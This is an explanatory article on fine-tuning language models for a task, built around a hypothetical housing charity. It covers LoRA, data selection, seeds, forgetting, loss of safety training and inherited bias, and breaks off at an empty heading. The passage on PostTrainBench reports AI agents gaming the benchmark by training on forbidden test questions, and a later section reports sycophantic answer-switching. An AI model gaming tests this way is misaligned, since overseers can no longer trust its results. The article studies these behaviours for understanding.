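# Fine-tuning language models for specific tasks: added bias, lost safety training and documentation

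## What fine-tuning changes in a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it does a particular job. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of learned numbers it computes with, and fine-tuning changes those numbers. Most organisations that fine-tune a model are downstream developers, which means they get the model from a provider, the organisation that trained it and offers it to others.

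A hypothetical housing charity receives several hundred messages a day from tenants. Most can wait, such as a question about a form or a dripping tap, but a few can't, such as a smell of gas or an eviction set for Thursday. The charity's caseworkers have labelled 3,000 old messages "urgent", "soon" or "routine", and it wants a model that labels new ones the same way. This is an ordinary task, and OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists classification first among the uses that suit the method.

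### The training a model has already had

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The provider feeds the model text from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Many companies don't disclose how much text they use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the amounts for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, released along with the training data. The institute trained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics, code and question answering.

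Before fine-tuning, a model continues text rather than answering requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then continued, as a web page might, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on social services and the rights of plant breeders. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

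Instruction training narrows the gap by showing a model pairs of requests and good answers. Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors to write such answers and to rank answers that models had produced. The written set covered about 13,000 prompts. After training on both kinds of data, a model with 1.3 billion weights gave answers that the contractors preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and no such training.

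Two other kinds of training rank answers by quality. Providers now use both routinely, and downstream developers can use them too. Preference training, in the form that OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes, takes two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no ready-made answers. The model writes its own, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains.

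Fine-tuning is much smaller in scale than pretraining. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version that reasons step by step on about 2.27 million supervised examples, 200,000 preference pairs and roughly 100,000 reinforcement prompts. For the 32-billion-weight version, the team spent about 47 days on pretraining and its follow-up stages and about nine days on everything after that.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, and it can be mixed in with other training. In Olmo 3, safety examples make up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million supervised examples, or 4%, and about 12,000 of the preference pairs. They adjust the same weights as examples about algebra do, so later training on something else can change how safely a model behaves. When the Olmo team ran the reinforcement stage of its larger model for another 21 days, on prompts about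 mathematics, coding, following instructions and general chat, the model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. But *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

### What the training optimises

When the charity fine-tunes the model, it repeats the supervised step with its own examples. The starting model (the model before the fine-tuning under discussion) is the provider's finished assistant, which has already had safety training.

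Each training example has a prompt, here a tenant's message and a request for a label, and a target answer. The training software calculates a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the target. Suppose the message is "No heating since Friday and we have a newborn" and the caseworker's label is "urgent". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The software works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over many batches of examples. When the probability reaches 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

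Longer answers work the same way, one token at a time. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the costs are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, which add up to 1.02. Written out in full, as in Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the aim is to choose weights that maximise

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the target answer, and the sum runs over every token of every answer in the training set.

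Because the loss is logarithmic, some examples change the weights more than others. Raising a target's probability from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 3.0, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers it by only 0.21. Messages that the model already sorts correctly therefore contribute little, and those whose labels it gave a low probability contribute most. This is useful when the unexpected label is right, but not when a caseworker clicked the wrong button.

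The sum also covers only the charity's examples. If an adjustment lowers the loss on urgency labels but also changes how the model responds to a question about sleeping pills, the sum does not include the second effect. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares this supervised objective with a common reinforcement learning objective, which subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model's answers. Plain supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty unless the developer adds one.

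It is less clear how deep the changes go. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it a format and a style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six pretrained models and their post-trained versions (which had been through instruction training and the stages around it). The task was to tell whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers given the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ordered the texts the wrong way round. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

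Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to an otherwise identical fine-tuning set. The models' answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages, though their internal representation of the texts had barely changed. The change was mostly in how the models turned that representation into an answer.

This fits the hypothesis only in part. In the two models where Laubrock could compare successive stages of training, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers, so "superficial" cannot mean that only the last steps of the computation change. Post-training can also improve answers. When Laubrock asked the models whether statements were true, some of them containing a "not", post-training corrected answers that several of the pretrained models had got wrong. The charity has more than the 2,000 labels that shifted the authorship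 answers. If its caseworkers labelled mostly emails, the fine-tuned model might sort emails well and text messages badly, and a test of only emails would not reveal this.

### Training a small part of the model

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, cite a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics-card memory per billion weights, or about 128 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion. A small charity does not own such hardware. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced.

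Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. LoRA freezes these entries and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W. B is a 4,096 by 8 matrix, and A is 8 by 4,096. Their product is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but training adjusts only the 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers in B and A, about 0.4% of the number in W. The 8 is the rank, which limits the correction to eight independent directions of change. A developer can raise the rank to make the correction more flexible. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the starting model.

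The trained B and A matrices, together called an adapter, make a small file. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the size of each saved fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on some of the matrices. A hundred customised versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the original model, instead of 35 terabytes. A developer can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or permanently add BA into W. Adding it changes practically every entry of W, even though training adjusted so few numbers. A small adapter takes little computation to train and little space to store, but its effect on the model's behaviour is not necessarily small.

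For jobs like the charity's, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning probably reduces quality very little. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when the settings were well chosen and all of the model's matrices had adapters. LoRA fell behind once the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. The charity's dataset is far below that limit. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.58 bits, so 3,000 of them carry under 5,000 bits, and a single rank-8 adapter on one matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers.

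The two methods are not interchangeable, though, even when their scores are equal. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices that each method produces and found that their structure differed markedly. Two versions of the charity's model could agree on every test message and still behave differently on inputs the charity never thought to test.

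### Prompting and retrieval

The charity could also leave the weights alone and use prompting, which means sending the provider's assistant an instruction ("Label this message urgent, soon or routine") and a dozen labelled examples ahead of each new message. With retrieval, software first searches a collection of documents, such as the charity's rules on emergency repairs, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Both methods change only the input, so the charity can return to the provider's original model by deleting the instruction or the documents.

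Qi and colleagues give the usual reasons for fine-tuning: it avoids processing a long prompt with every request, and it often gives better and more consistent results. Whether it is the better choice depends on the task. A list of on-call plumbers that changes weekly belongs in a document that the software can look up, because a fine-tuned model would need retraining every week. Fine-tuning is better suited to teaching a sense of what counts as urgent, which is easier to show through thousands of past decisions than to write down as an instruction.

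### Who holds the data, the training and the model

A downstream developer can change a model's weights in two ways, which divide control between developer and provider very differently. The first is a fine-tuning service, in which the provider does the training and keeps the weights private. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, the customer collects examples, uploads them, starts a training job and evaluates the result. The customer then sends requests to the new model over the internet. *ALTO* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell such services. OpenAI is closing its own, and the last customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

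Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer runs the training on its own or rented machines. Li and colleagues note that an individual can now fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

| | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The customer chooses them, but the provider receives them and can screen them | The developer chooses them and need not show them to the provider |
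| Training | The provider runs it and decides which settings to offer | The developer runs it, with any method and any settings |
| Finished model | The provider hosts it and can withdraw it | The developer holds the weights and can copy, alter or publish them |

A provider can tightly control fine-tuning done through its own service. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider has no technical means to inspect the training examples, test the result or take the model back.

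Some arrangements fall in between, as when a cloud company trains an open-weight model for a customer and hands over the adapter. The charity's decision may depend on its messages, which contain names, addresses, illnesses and debts. With a service, it would not have to run any hardware, but it would have to send 3,000 of those messages to another company. If it downloaded an open-weight model, it could keep the messages in the building, but it alone would be responsible for checking what the training did to the model.

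## The choices a developer makes, and what poor ones cost

The charity has to decide whether to fine-tune at all, which model to start from, which examples to train on and how many, who writes the answers, what learning rate to use, how many passes to make over the data, which score to optimise, and when to stop. No formula gives the right choices for every task. Published defaults are reasonable first guesses, but a bad guess can waste the caseworkers' labelling or the training budget, or lose the accuracy the charity was paying for.

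### Whether to fine-tune at all

Fine-tuning costs money up front and can save a little on each message afterwards. Suppose the charity spends £2,000 on checking the labels, training and testing, and a small fine-tuned model then labels a message for 0.1p, while a larger prompted model does it for 1p. The charity saves 0.9p a message, so it breaks even after about 222,000 messages, which takes about two years at 300 a day. If the larger model cost half as much, breaking even would take more than four and a half years.

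Computation follows the same pattern as price. *MELABenchv1* (2025), which compares the two approaches on Maltese, estimates that training a small model called mT5-Small took about as much computation as using it a million times. But each use took far less computation than prompting a large model.

Small fine-tuned models have done well on accuracy against larger prompted ones. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) scored texts for qualities such as fear of immigration. An 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 500 labelled pairs came close to the best prompting of a model nine times its size. On a second dataset, DeBERTa, a much smaller model, beat the best prompting after 500 pairs, though it needed more pairs to get its errors as small. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on 21,000 samples beat GPT-3.5 prompted with either three examples or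 none.

The charity has a seventh as many labels as that last study, and the prompted models in both studies are old (GPT-3.5 dates from 2022). The results are therefore weak evidence about how a small model would compare with a current one. The charity can check this cheaply by prompting a current model to label 300 old messages and counting the mistakes. If the result is good enough, the only benefit of spending £2,000 on fine-tuning would be a lower cost per message.

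### The starting model

Starting models with similar specifications can respond differently to the same training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used one training recipe to teach models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They chose models that use about the same number of weights per token, so that running costs would be similar. After training, Alibaba's model used a third as many tokens per question as before, which made it cheaper to run, while OpenAI's used 1.6 times as many, which made it more expensive.

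The two researchers also report that, in an early draft, they wrongly concluded their fine-tuned Alibaba model had gained 12.6 points on commonsense questions. They had compared it with OpenAI's starting model. Compared with its own starting model, it had lost 6.6 points. The charity should score its starting model on the same messages before training, or it won't know whether the training helped.

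A developer who uses a fine-tuning service also depends on how long the provider keeps the starting model available. OpenAI runs a customer's fine-tuned model only until it retires the starting model, which may happen before the charity's two years are up.

### The examples, and who writes the answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for a small dataset in *LIMA* (2023). They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on 1,000 examples, 750 chosen from sources such as question-and-answer forums and 250 written or edited by hand. They then trained the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 AI-generated examples, and asked crowd workers to compare the two models' answers to 300 prompts. The workers tended to prefer the answers from the model trained on 1,000 examples.

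That comparison changed both the number of examples and their quality. To separate the two effects, the team trained a smaller model on 2,000 forum answers, with and without quality filters, and had ChatGPT grade the results on a six-point scale. Filtering raised the score by half a point, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect.

Later work has cast doubt on the need to choose examples carefully, though less on the idea that a small number is enough. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. AI judges rated the resulting models above ones trained on LIMA's hand-picked set. Long answers may contain more to learn from, as the team suggests, or the judges may be biased toward long answers.

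Random selection has also been hard to beat. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine selection methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples. When they picked 10,000 examples for one task at a time from the full pool, a random sample balanced across sources gave an average score of 41.1, while a method that picks examples the model predicts poorly scored 30.4. The best method, RDS+, scored 50.5. It uses a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task to find training examples that produce similar internal states in the model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got no such gain from ranking their Greek examples by the structure of the reasoning. The top quarter scored 69.5, a random quarter 69.0 and the whole pool 69.5, so training on the other three-quarters took more time without measurably improving accuracy.

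These teams were choosing from large mixed pools, mostly to build general assistants. The charity's 3,000 messages are all on topic, and it has to decide whether to label more. It can train on a quarter, a half and all of them and see whether accuracy is still rising. If 5% of messages are urgent, it has only 150 urgent examples, and labelling another 3,000 at random would add only about 150 more. Searching old records for messages that led to an emergency call-out would find urgent examples faster, but they would then be more common in training than in the inbox, so the charity would have to judge how many to add this way.

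The quality of a fine-tuned model also depends on where the training answers come from. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on worked maths solutions written by two other models. With solutions from an 8-billion-weight model, quadrupling the amount of training raised the best share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-weight model, the same increase lowered it from 54.0% to 49.5%, so a developer who tried to make up for the smaller model's solutions with more training would have added expense and made the result worse.

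Oddly, training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones. A long solution can contain plenty of useful reasoning even if its final answer is wrong. The charity's labels are single words, so a wrong label contains no useful reasoning. Before training, two caseworkers could independently label the same 200 messages. If they agree on only 88%, a model that matches one of them 95% of the time has probably learned that person's habits, which may also be unfair to some tenants.

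### Learning rate and passes

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The simplest update replaces the weights θ with θ − ηg, where g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the learning rate. If η is too small, the model barely changes before the training budget runs out. If it is too large, the updates overshoot and training can collapse. The learning rate can also affect how much of the model's safety training survives.

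Researchers have published many refinements of LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter, and have often reported large gains. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that 46 of 64 earlier papers gave results at one fixed learning rate. They then compared nine refinements with plain LoRA across a wide range of rates. Each method had its own best range, and one refinement's differed from plain LoRA's by a factor of ten. Once the rate was tuned for each method, the best results of all ten were within 1–2% of each other.

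*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. At a very low rate, a refinement called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 11 points on school maths problems, but across the whole range of rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most refinements. The charity can reasonably use plain LoRA and use its budget to try several learning rates.

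The number of passes is harder to guess. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how often the model saw each example. One pass over 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17% on hard maths and science questions, while 32 passes over 1,600 examples gave 39%. Much of the difference may come from the models learning to finish their answers within the length limit, which they did 24% of the time after one pass and 89% after 32. The charity needs only one-word labels, which won't reach that limit, so its case for many passes is weaker. Too many passes can also do harm. A 4-billion-weight model peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

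### The score, and when to stop

Suppose that 15 of 300 messages the charity keeps out of training are urgent. One model misses six urgent messages and mislabels six non-urgent ones, for an accuracy of 96%. A second misses one urgent message and mislabels 17 non-urgent ones, for 94%. A model that never used the label "urgent" could still reach 95%. If the charity optimises accuracy, it will choose the first model. The second is better if missing an urgent message is more than 2.2 times as bad as mislabelling a non-urgent one, as it surely is when the message reports a gas leak.

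Kirouane and Petrocheilos met the same problem in a logic test with three possible answers. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 67%, so they instead averaged the success rates for each type of answer, which cut that strategy's score to 33%. A setting can also improve one measure without reliably improving another. In *Exploring Variability in Fine-Tuned Models for Text Classification with DistilBERT* (2025), Lorenzoni, Portugal and colleagues examined 55 published versions of one small model and found that higher learning rates went with lower loss but not with consistently better accuracy. This is weak evidence because other people had trained the models in different ways.

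A common rule is to stop training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. In both studies that checked, this rule would have stopped training too early. Kopiczko and colleagues saw scores keep improving as that loss rose, and level off only once the model had memorised its training answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that held-out loss did not track the quality of LIMA's answers, so they read its answers to 50 prompts and manually chose a version between the fifth and tenth passes. The charity could instead score the model's labels after each pass, using whatever weight it has given to missed urgent messages.

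### What 27 runs can show

The charity sets aside 300 messages for choosing between runs and another 300 for a final test, which leaves 2,400 for training. It tries every combination of three learning rates, three dataset sizes (600, 1,200 and 2,400 messages) and three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples and the adapter's initial values. The resulting 27 runs use about 16 times as much computation as a single run on all 2,400 messages.

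Suppose all nine combinations of rate and size are equally good, with an average score of 88% on the selection messages and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between individual runs. The best of 27 runs will, on average, be about two standard deviations above the mean, so the charity will see a top score of about 91%. If it retrained with the same settings and a new seed, it should expect 88%.

The chosen model would probably score between 88% and 91% on new messages. Scores vary across seeds partly because some seeds produce better models and partly because some runs happen to do well on those particular 300 messages. If the two sources contribute equally to the variance, the chosen model will score about 89.5% on new messages. The charity should therefore report the model's score on the final 300, which played no part in the choice, along with the average and range across seeds. The score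 on the final 300 is still uncertain by about 3.5 points either way.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured the effect of seeds on BERT, a leading model of the time. They fine-tuned it 2,100 times across four tasks, changing only the seeds. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points, partly because some runs failed and did little better than always giving the most common answer. The expected best score was still rising after hundreds of runs, so a team could report a better result by running more attempts. The researchers also found that they could often identify bad runs early and save computation by stopping them.

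The problem persists in larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 36-billion-weight model three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but they show that a difference of a few points between two single runs means little. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that researchers rarely compare seeds this way because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

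Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for how many seeds a fair comparison needs. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two settings, at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

n = 2 × (3.24 σ / Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With the charity's σ of 1.5 points, a 3-point difference takes six runs per setting and a 1-point difference takes 48. The charity has nine runs at each learning rate if it pools the dataset sizes, which is enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 points. If two rates are closer than that, it may as well pick either and stop searching.

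Models with nearly equal accuracy can also give different answers to the same questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, with five seeds on 13 tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by a quarter of a percentage point, yet any two versions disagreed on about 5% of the questions. At that rate, changing the seed would change the labels on about 15 of the charity's 300 messages a day.

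### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting. This happened to an early version of the Greek model, which reasoned in Greek on all 1,000 test questions, even when the instructions told it to reason in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained it on examples in both languages, and it then reasoned in whichever language the question used. But it still followed explicit requests to think in English less than half the time.

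Other losses were smaller than they looked. After fine-tuning, the Alibaba model's maths score fell from 92.9 to 83.3, but among answers that followed the requested format it fell only from 96.0 to 95.8. The model could still do the maths but had become worse at putting its answer where the scoring software looked for it. On commonsense questions, all 12 fine-tuned versions that the researchers checked seemed to have got worse, by 3 points, but when the researchers asked the same questions in a stricter format, they found a gain of 1.7 points.

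Format failures still affect the user. If the charity's software accepts only one of three words and the model answers with a sentence, the message may go unsorted. But format failures are much easier to repair than lost knowledge. A round of reinforcement training cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%.

Developers usually guard against forgetting by mixing some general examples into the training set, which makes each run longer. Whether that is worth it depends on what else the model has to do. A charity that uses the model only to label messages loses nothing if the model gets worse at writing letters. If caseworkers will also use it to draft replies, the charity needs to test the model's drafts before and after training.

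### Handing the choices to software

AI agents can now make most of these decisions themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours on one graphics card. The agents found their own data and chose their own settings. The best agent averaged 23.2%, or 27.9% in a later version of *PostTrainBench*, compared with 51.1% for the model providers' own trained versions. Agents sometimes outperformed the providers on single narrow tasks. One agent trained a Google model only to write correct commands for other software and reached 89%, while Google's own version, trained for many uses, scored 67%.

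Some agents raised the score without improving the model. The rules forbade training on the test questions, but the most successful agent, Claude Opus 4.6, broke rules of this kind in 12 of 84 runs, according to the AI judge that checked them. Another agent copied a set of 448 science questions into its training data ten times.

Agents also tend to stick with their first plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 attempts at the benchmark. The agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting settings, but they changed the training method, data source or training stages in only 2.1% of the steps between training runs. In a follow-up experiment, an agent accepted all 22 of an automated reviewer's suggestions about details but none of its 21 suggestions about changing strategy. When a person told the agent to switch strategy partway through,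 the final score was up to 17 points higher than when it carried on alone.

These weaknesses may not last, since the best agent's average score more than doubled in the six months before the first version of the benchmark paper. But a better agent would still need a score to optimize, as does software that only selects data. RDS+ needs examples of the target task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) describes another method that beats random selection, which needs a validation set that someone has to choose. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that the closer the selected data was to the target examples, by a gradient-based measure, the better the model did on the target task. Different selection rules also improve different abilities. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared two rules and found that the one that did better on a chat benchmark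 did worse on a reasoning benchmark.

If the charity's target examples were all emails, the software would look for data that resembles emails, even if many tenants send texts. If the charity asked for the highest accuracy, a perfect search would return the model that is 96% accurate but misses six of 15 urgent messages. Automation can save the charity most of the work of the 27 runs, but someone who knows the tenants still has to choose the test messages and decide how much worse missing an eviction is than raising a false alarm.

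## Bias that fine-tuning adds and bias it inherits

Suppose the charity's fine-tuned model misses 8% of urgent messages from tenants who grew up speaking English and 20% of those from tenants who learned it as adults, even though the second group's emergencies are just as serious. A bias is a systematic or unfair skew like this one, and the 12-point gap is one measure of its size.

Part of the gap may have existed before the fine-tuning. If the starting model already had a gap of 9 points when prompted to do the same job, those 9 points are inherited bias. The other 3 are introduced bias, which appears or grows because of the fine-tuning. Both terms depend on which model counts as the starting model. Any bias that the provider introduced through its own instruction training is inherited bias for the charity.

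### Bias and deliberate policy

People who call a model biased are comparing it with a standard, which they often leave unstated. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of the word. The choice of standard can determine whether a model counts as biased. Suppose 8% of messages from second-language speakers are urgent, against 4% of everyone else's. A model that labelled every message correctly would mark the first group's messages as urgent twice as often. It would be biased if the standard were equal shares of urgent labels, but not if it were equal miss rates. Equal miss rates suit the charity better because it wants the model to find emergencies.

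A skew can also be deliberate. The charity might favour families by telling its caseworkers to mark any heating failure urgent if there is a baby in the home. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between the standpoint of a model's makers, the behaviour they intend and the behaviour the model shows. The baby rule is intended behaviour, so the charity can publish it in a model card (a short document about what a model is for and how it behaves), defend it to a tenant without children, and test whether the model follows it. The 12-point gap is behaviour that the model shows but nobody at the charity intended. The same distinction applies to tone. The charity may choose a brisk, formal style for drafted replies, but the model is biased if it uses that style only for tenants with foreign names.

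A deliberate policy can still be unfair. A rule that well-written messages go first would hurt the same tenants as the 12-point gap does. But the charity would have to fix it differently, by changing the rule, because a model that followed the rule perfectly would still do harm.

Most published tests don't measure missed emergencies. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, distinguish representational harm, such as repeating a stereotype, from allocational harm, such as unfairly denying someone an opportunity. A missed gas leak is closer to allocational harm. Many of the studies below test for representational harm or something more abstract, so their figures are better evidence of where biases come from than of how many tenants would be harmed.

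### Crossing two models with two datasets

A single fine-tuned model can't show whether different data or a different starting model would have reduced its bias. A crossed design can. The charity trains two starting models on each of two datasets, say labels from two of its offices, and measures the gap in all four results. These figures are invented:

| Gap in miss rates (points) | Office 1's labels | Office 2's labels | Average |
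|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model A | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Starting model B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 6.5 | 8.5 | |

Changing the starting model changes the gap by 7 points and changing the dataset changes it by 2, so the charity should worry first about which model it starts from. In this table, office 2's labels add 2 points whichever model the charity uses. In real results, the dataset's effect can depend on the model. For example, the same labels could widen model A's gap and reverse model B's.

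The table doesn't show how much of the bias is inherited, because it has no measurements from before the training. Suppose model A began with a gap of 11 points and model B with a gap of 1. Training on the same Office 1 labels would then have reduced A's bias by one point and increased B's by two.

Measuring gaps this small is hard. Even if the charity used all of its roughly 150 urgent messages for testing, half from each group, and the miss rates were around 15%, each gap would be uncertain by about 11 points either way. The charity could get a more precise estimate by writing each urgent message in two versions, one in fluent English and one with a learner's typical mistakes, and counting how often the label changes. If the model rarely misses the fluent version while catching the other, the charity could use 150 pairs to measure a 12-point gap to within about 6 points. It would also need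 to run each of the four combinations with several seeds.

### Biases that follow the starting model

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* used a crossed design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds per combination. They scored the resulting 12 models on 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked the models what level of a resource to allocate, with and without first asking whether the level should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the irrelevant detail, here the 74% figure, moved the answers in the direction the bias predicts.

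The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a position in space and measured the distances between models. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model were on average 1.18 apart, and those from different starting models were 1.33 apart. The average was 1.24 for models fine-tuned on the same dataset and 1.28 for those fine-tuned on different datasets. The starting model therefore predicted the pattern of biases better than the dataset did, although models that shared a starting model still differed a good deal. The same ordering held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

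Biases that come from pretraining may not be visible until a model is fine-tuned. On one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is), pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03. Their original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning datasets, most OLMo-based models still scored below zero and most T5-based ones above it. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning would make this bias look newly added, even though its direction depended mostly on the pretrained model. A developer could not have predicted the bias from the pretrained model's near-zero score alone.

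The study has several limitations. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in training text, so the effect it attributes to pretraining includes every difference between them. To save money, the researchers used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Averaged over seeds, their models' bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The study also started from models that had only been pretrained, while a downstream developer like the charity usually starts from a finished assistant.

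Research on social stereotypes has found a similar pattern. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 model versions saved at different points in training. It compared the probabilities each version gave to pairs of sentences, such as one calling the people of a country lazy and one calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level through instruction and preference training.

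Post-training did change individual biases, strengthening stereotypes about professions by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in a Qwen model, and weakening them by 9% in a Llama model. Averages can also hide large differences. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of one pretrained model that differed only in seed, the overall score on one test varied by 4 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

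### A bias that arrives after pretraining

Other biases seem to come mainly from the later stages of training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the pretrained and finished versions of five models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one suggested by a cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. In four of the five models, the pretrained version switched less than 5% as often as the finished one. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times before its provider's post-training and about 5,950 times after it.

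Gupta and colleagues could also test OLMo 2 at the stages between its pretrained and finished versions. Among questions that the model got right without a cue, the share it got wrong with one rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference training. At least in this model, most of the change came from imitating written answers rather than from rankings by people who liked agreement. Qwen 2.5 was the only one of the five models whose pretrained version followed cues more often than its finished version. Its provider had used earlier instruction-trained models to filter and write some of the pretraining text, which may have passed on the tendency to follow cues, though Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

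All of these answers were single letters with no reasoning, so the rates may be different for a model that reasons first. But the charity's labels are also short answers. A tenant might write, "It's probably nothing urgent, but water is coming through the light fitting." A model that gives too much weight to the first half will label the message "routine", and this will happen most often to tenants who play down their problems.

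The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different biases. A model can pick up associations between groups and traits from ordinary text, while a tendency to agree with users probably depends more on training in how to respond to them. The charity's starting model has had both kinds of training and may have both kinds of bias.

### The Bengali audit

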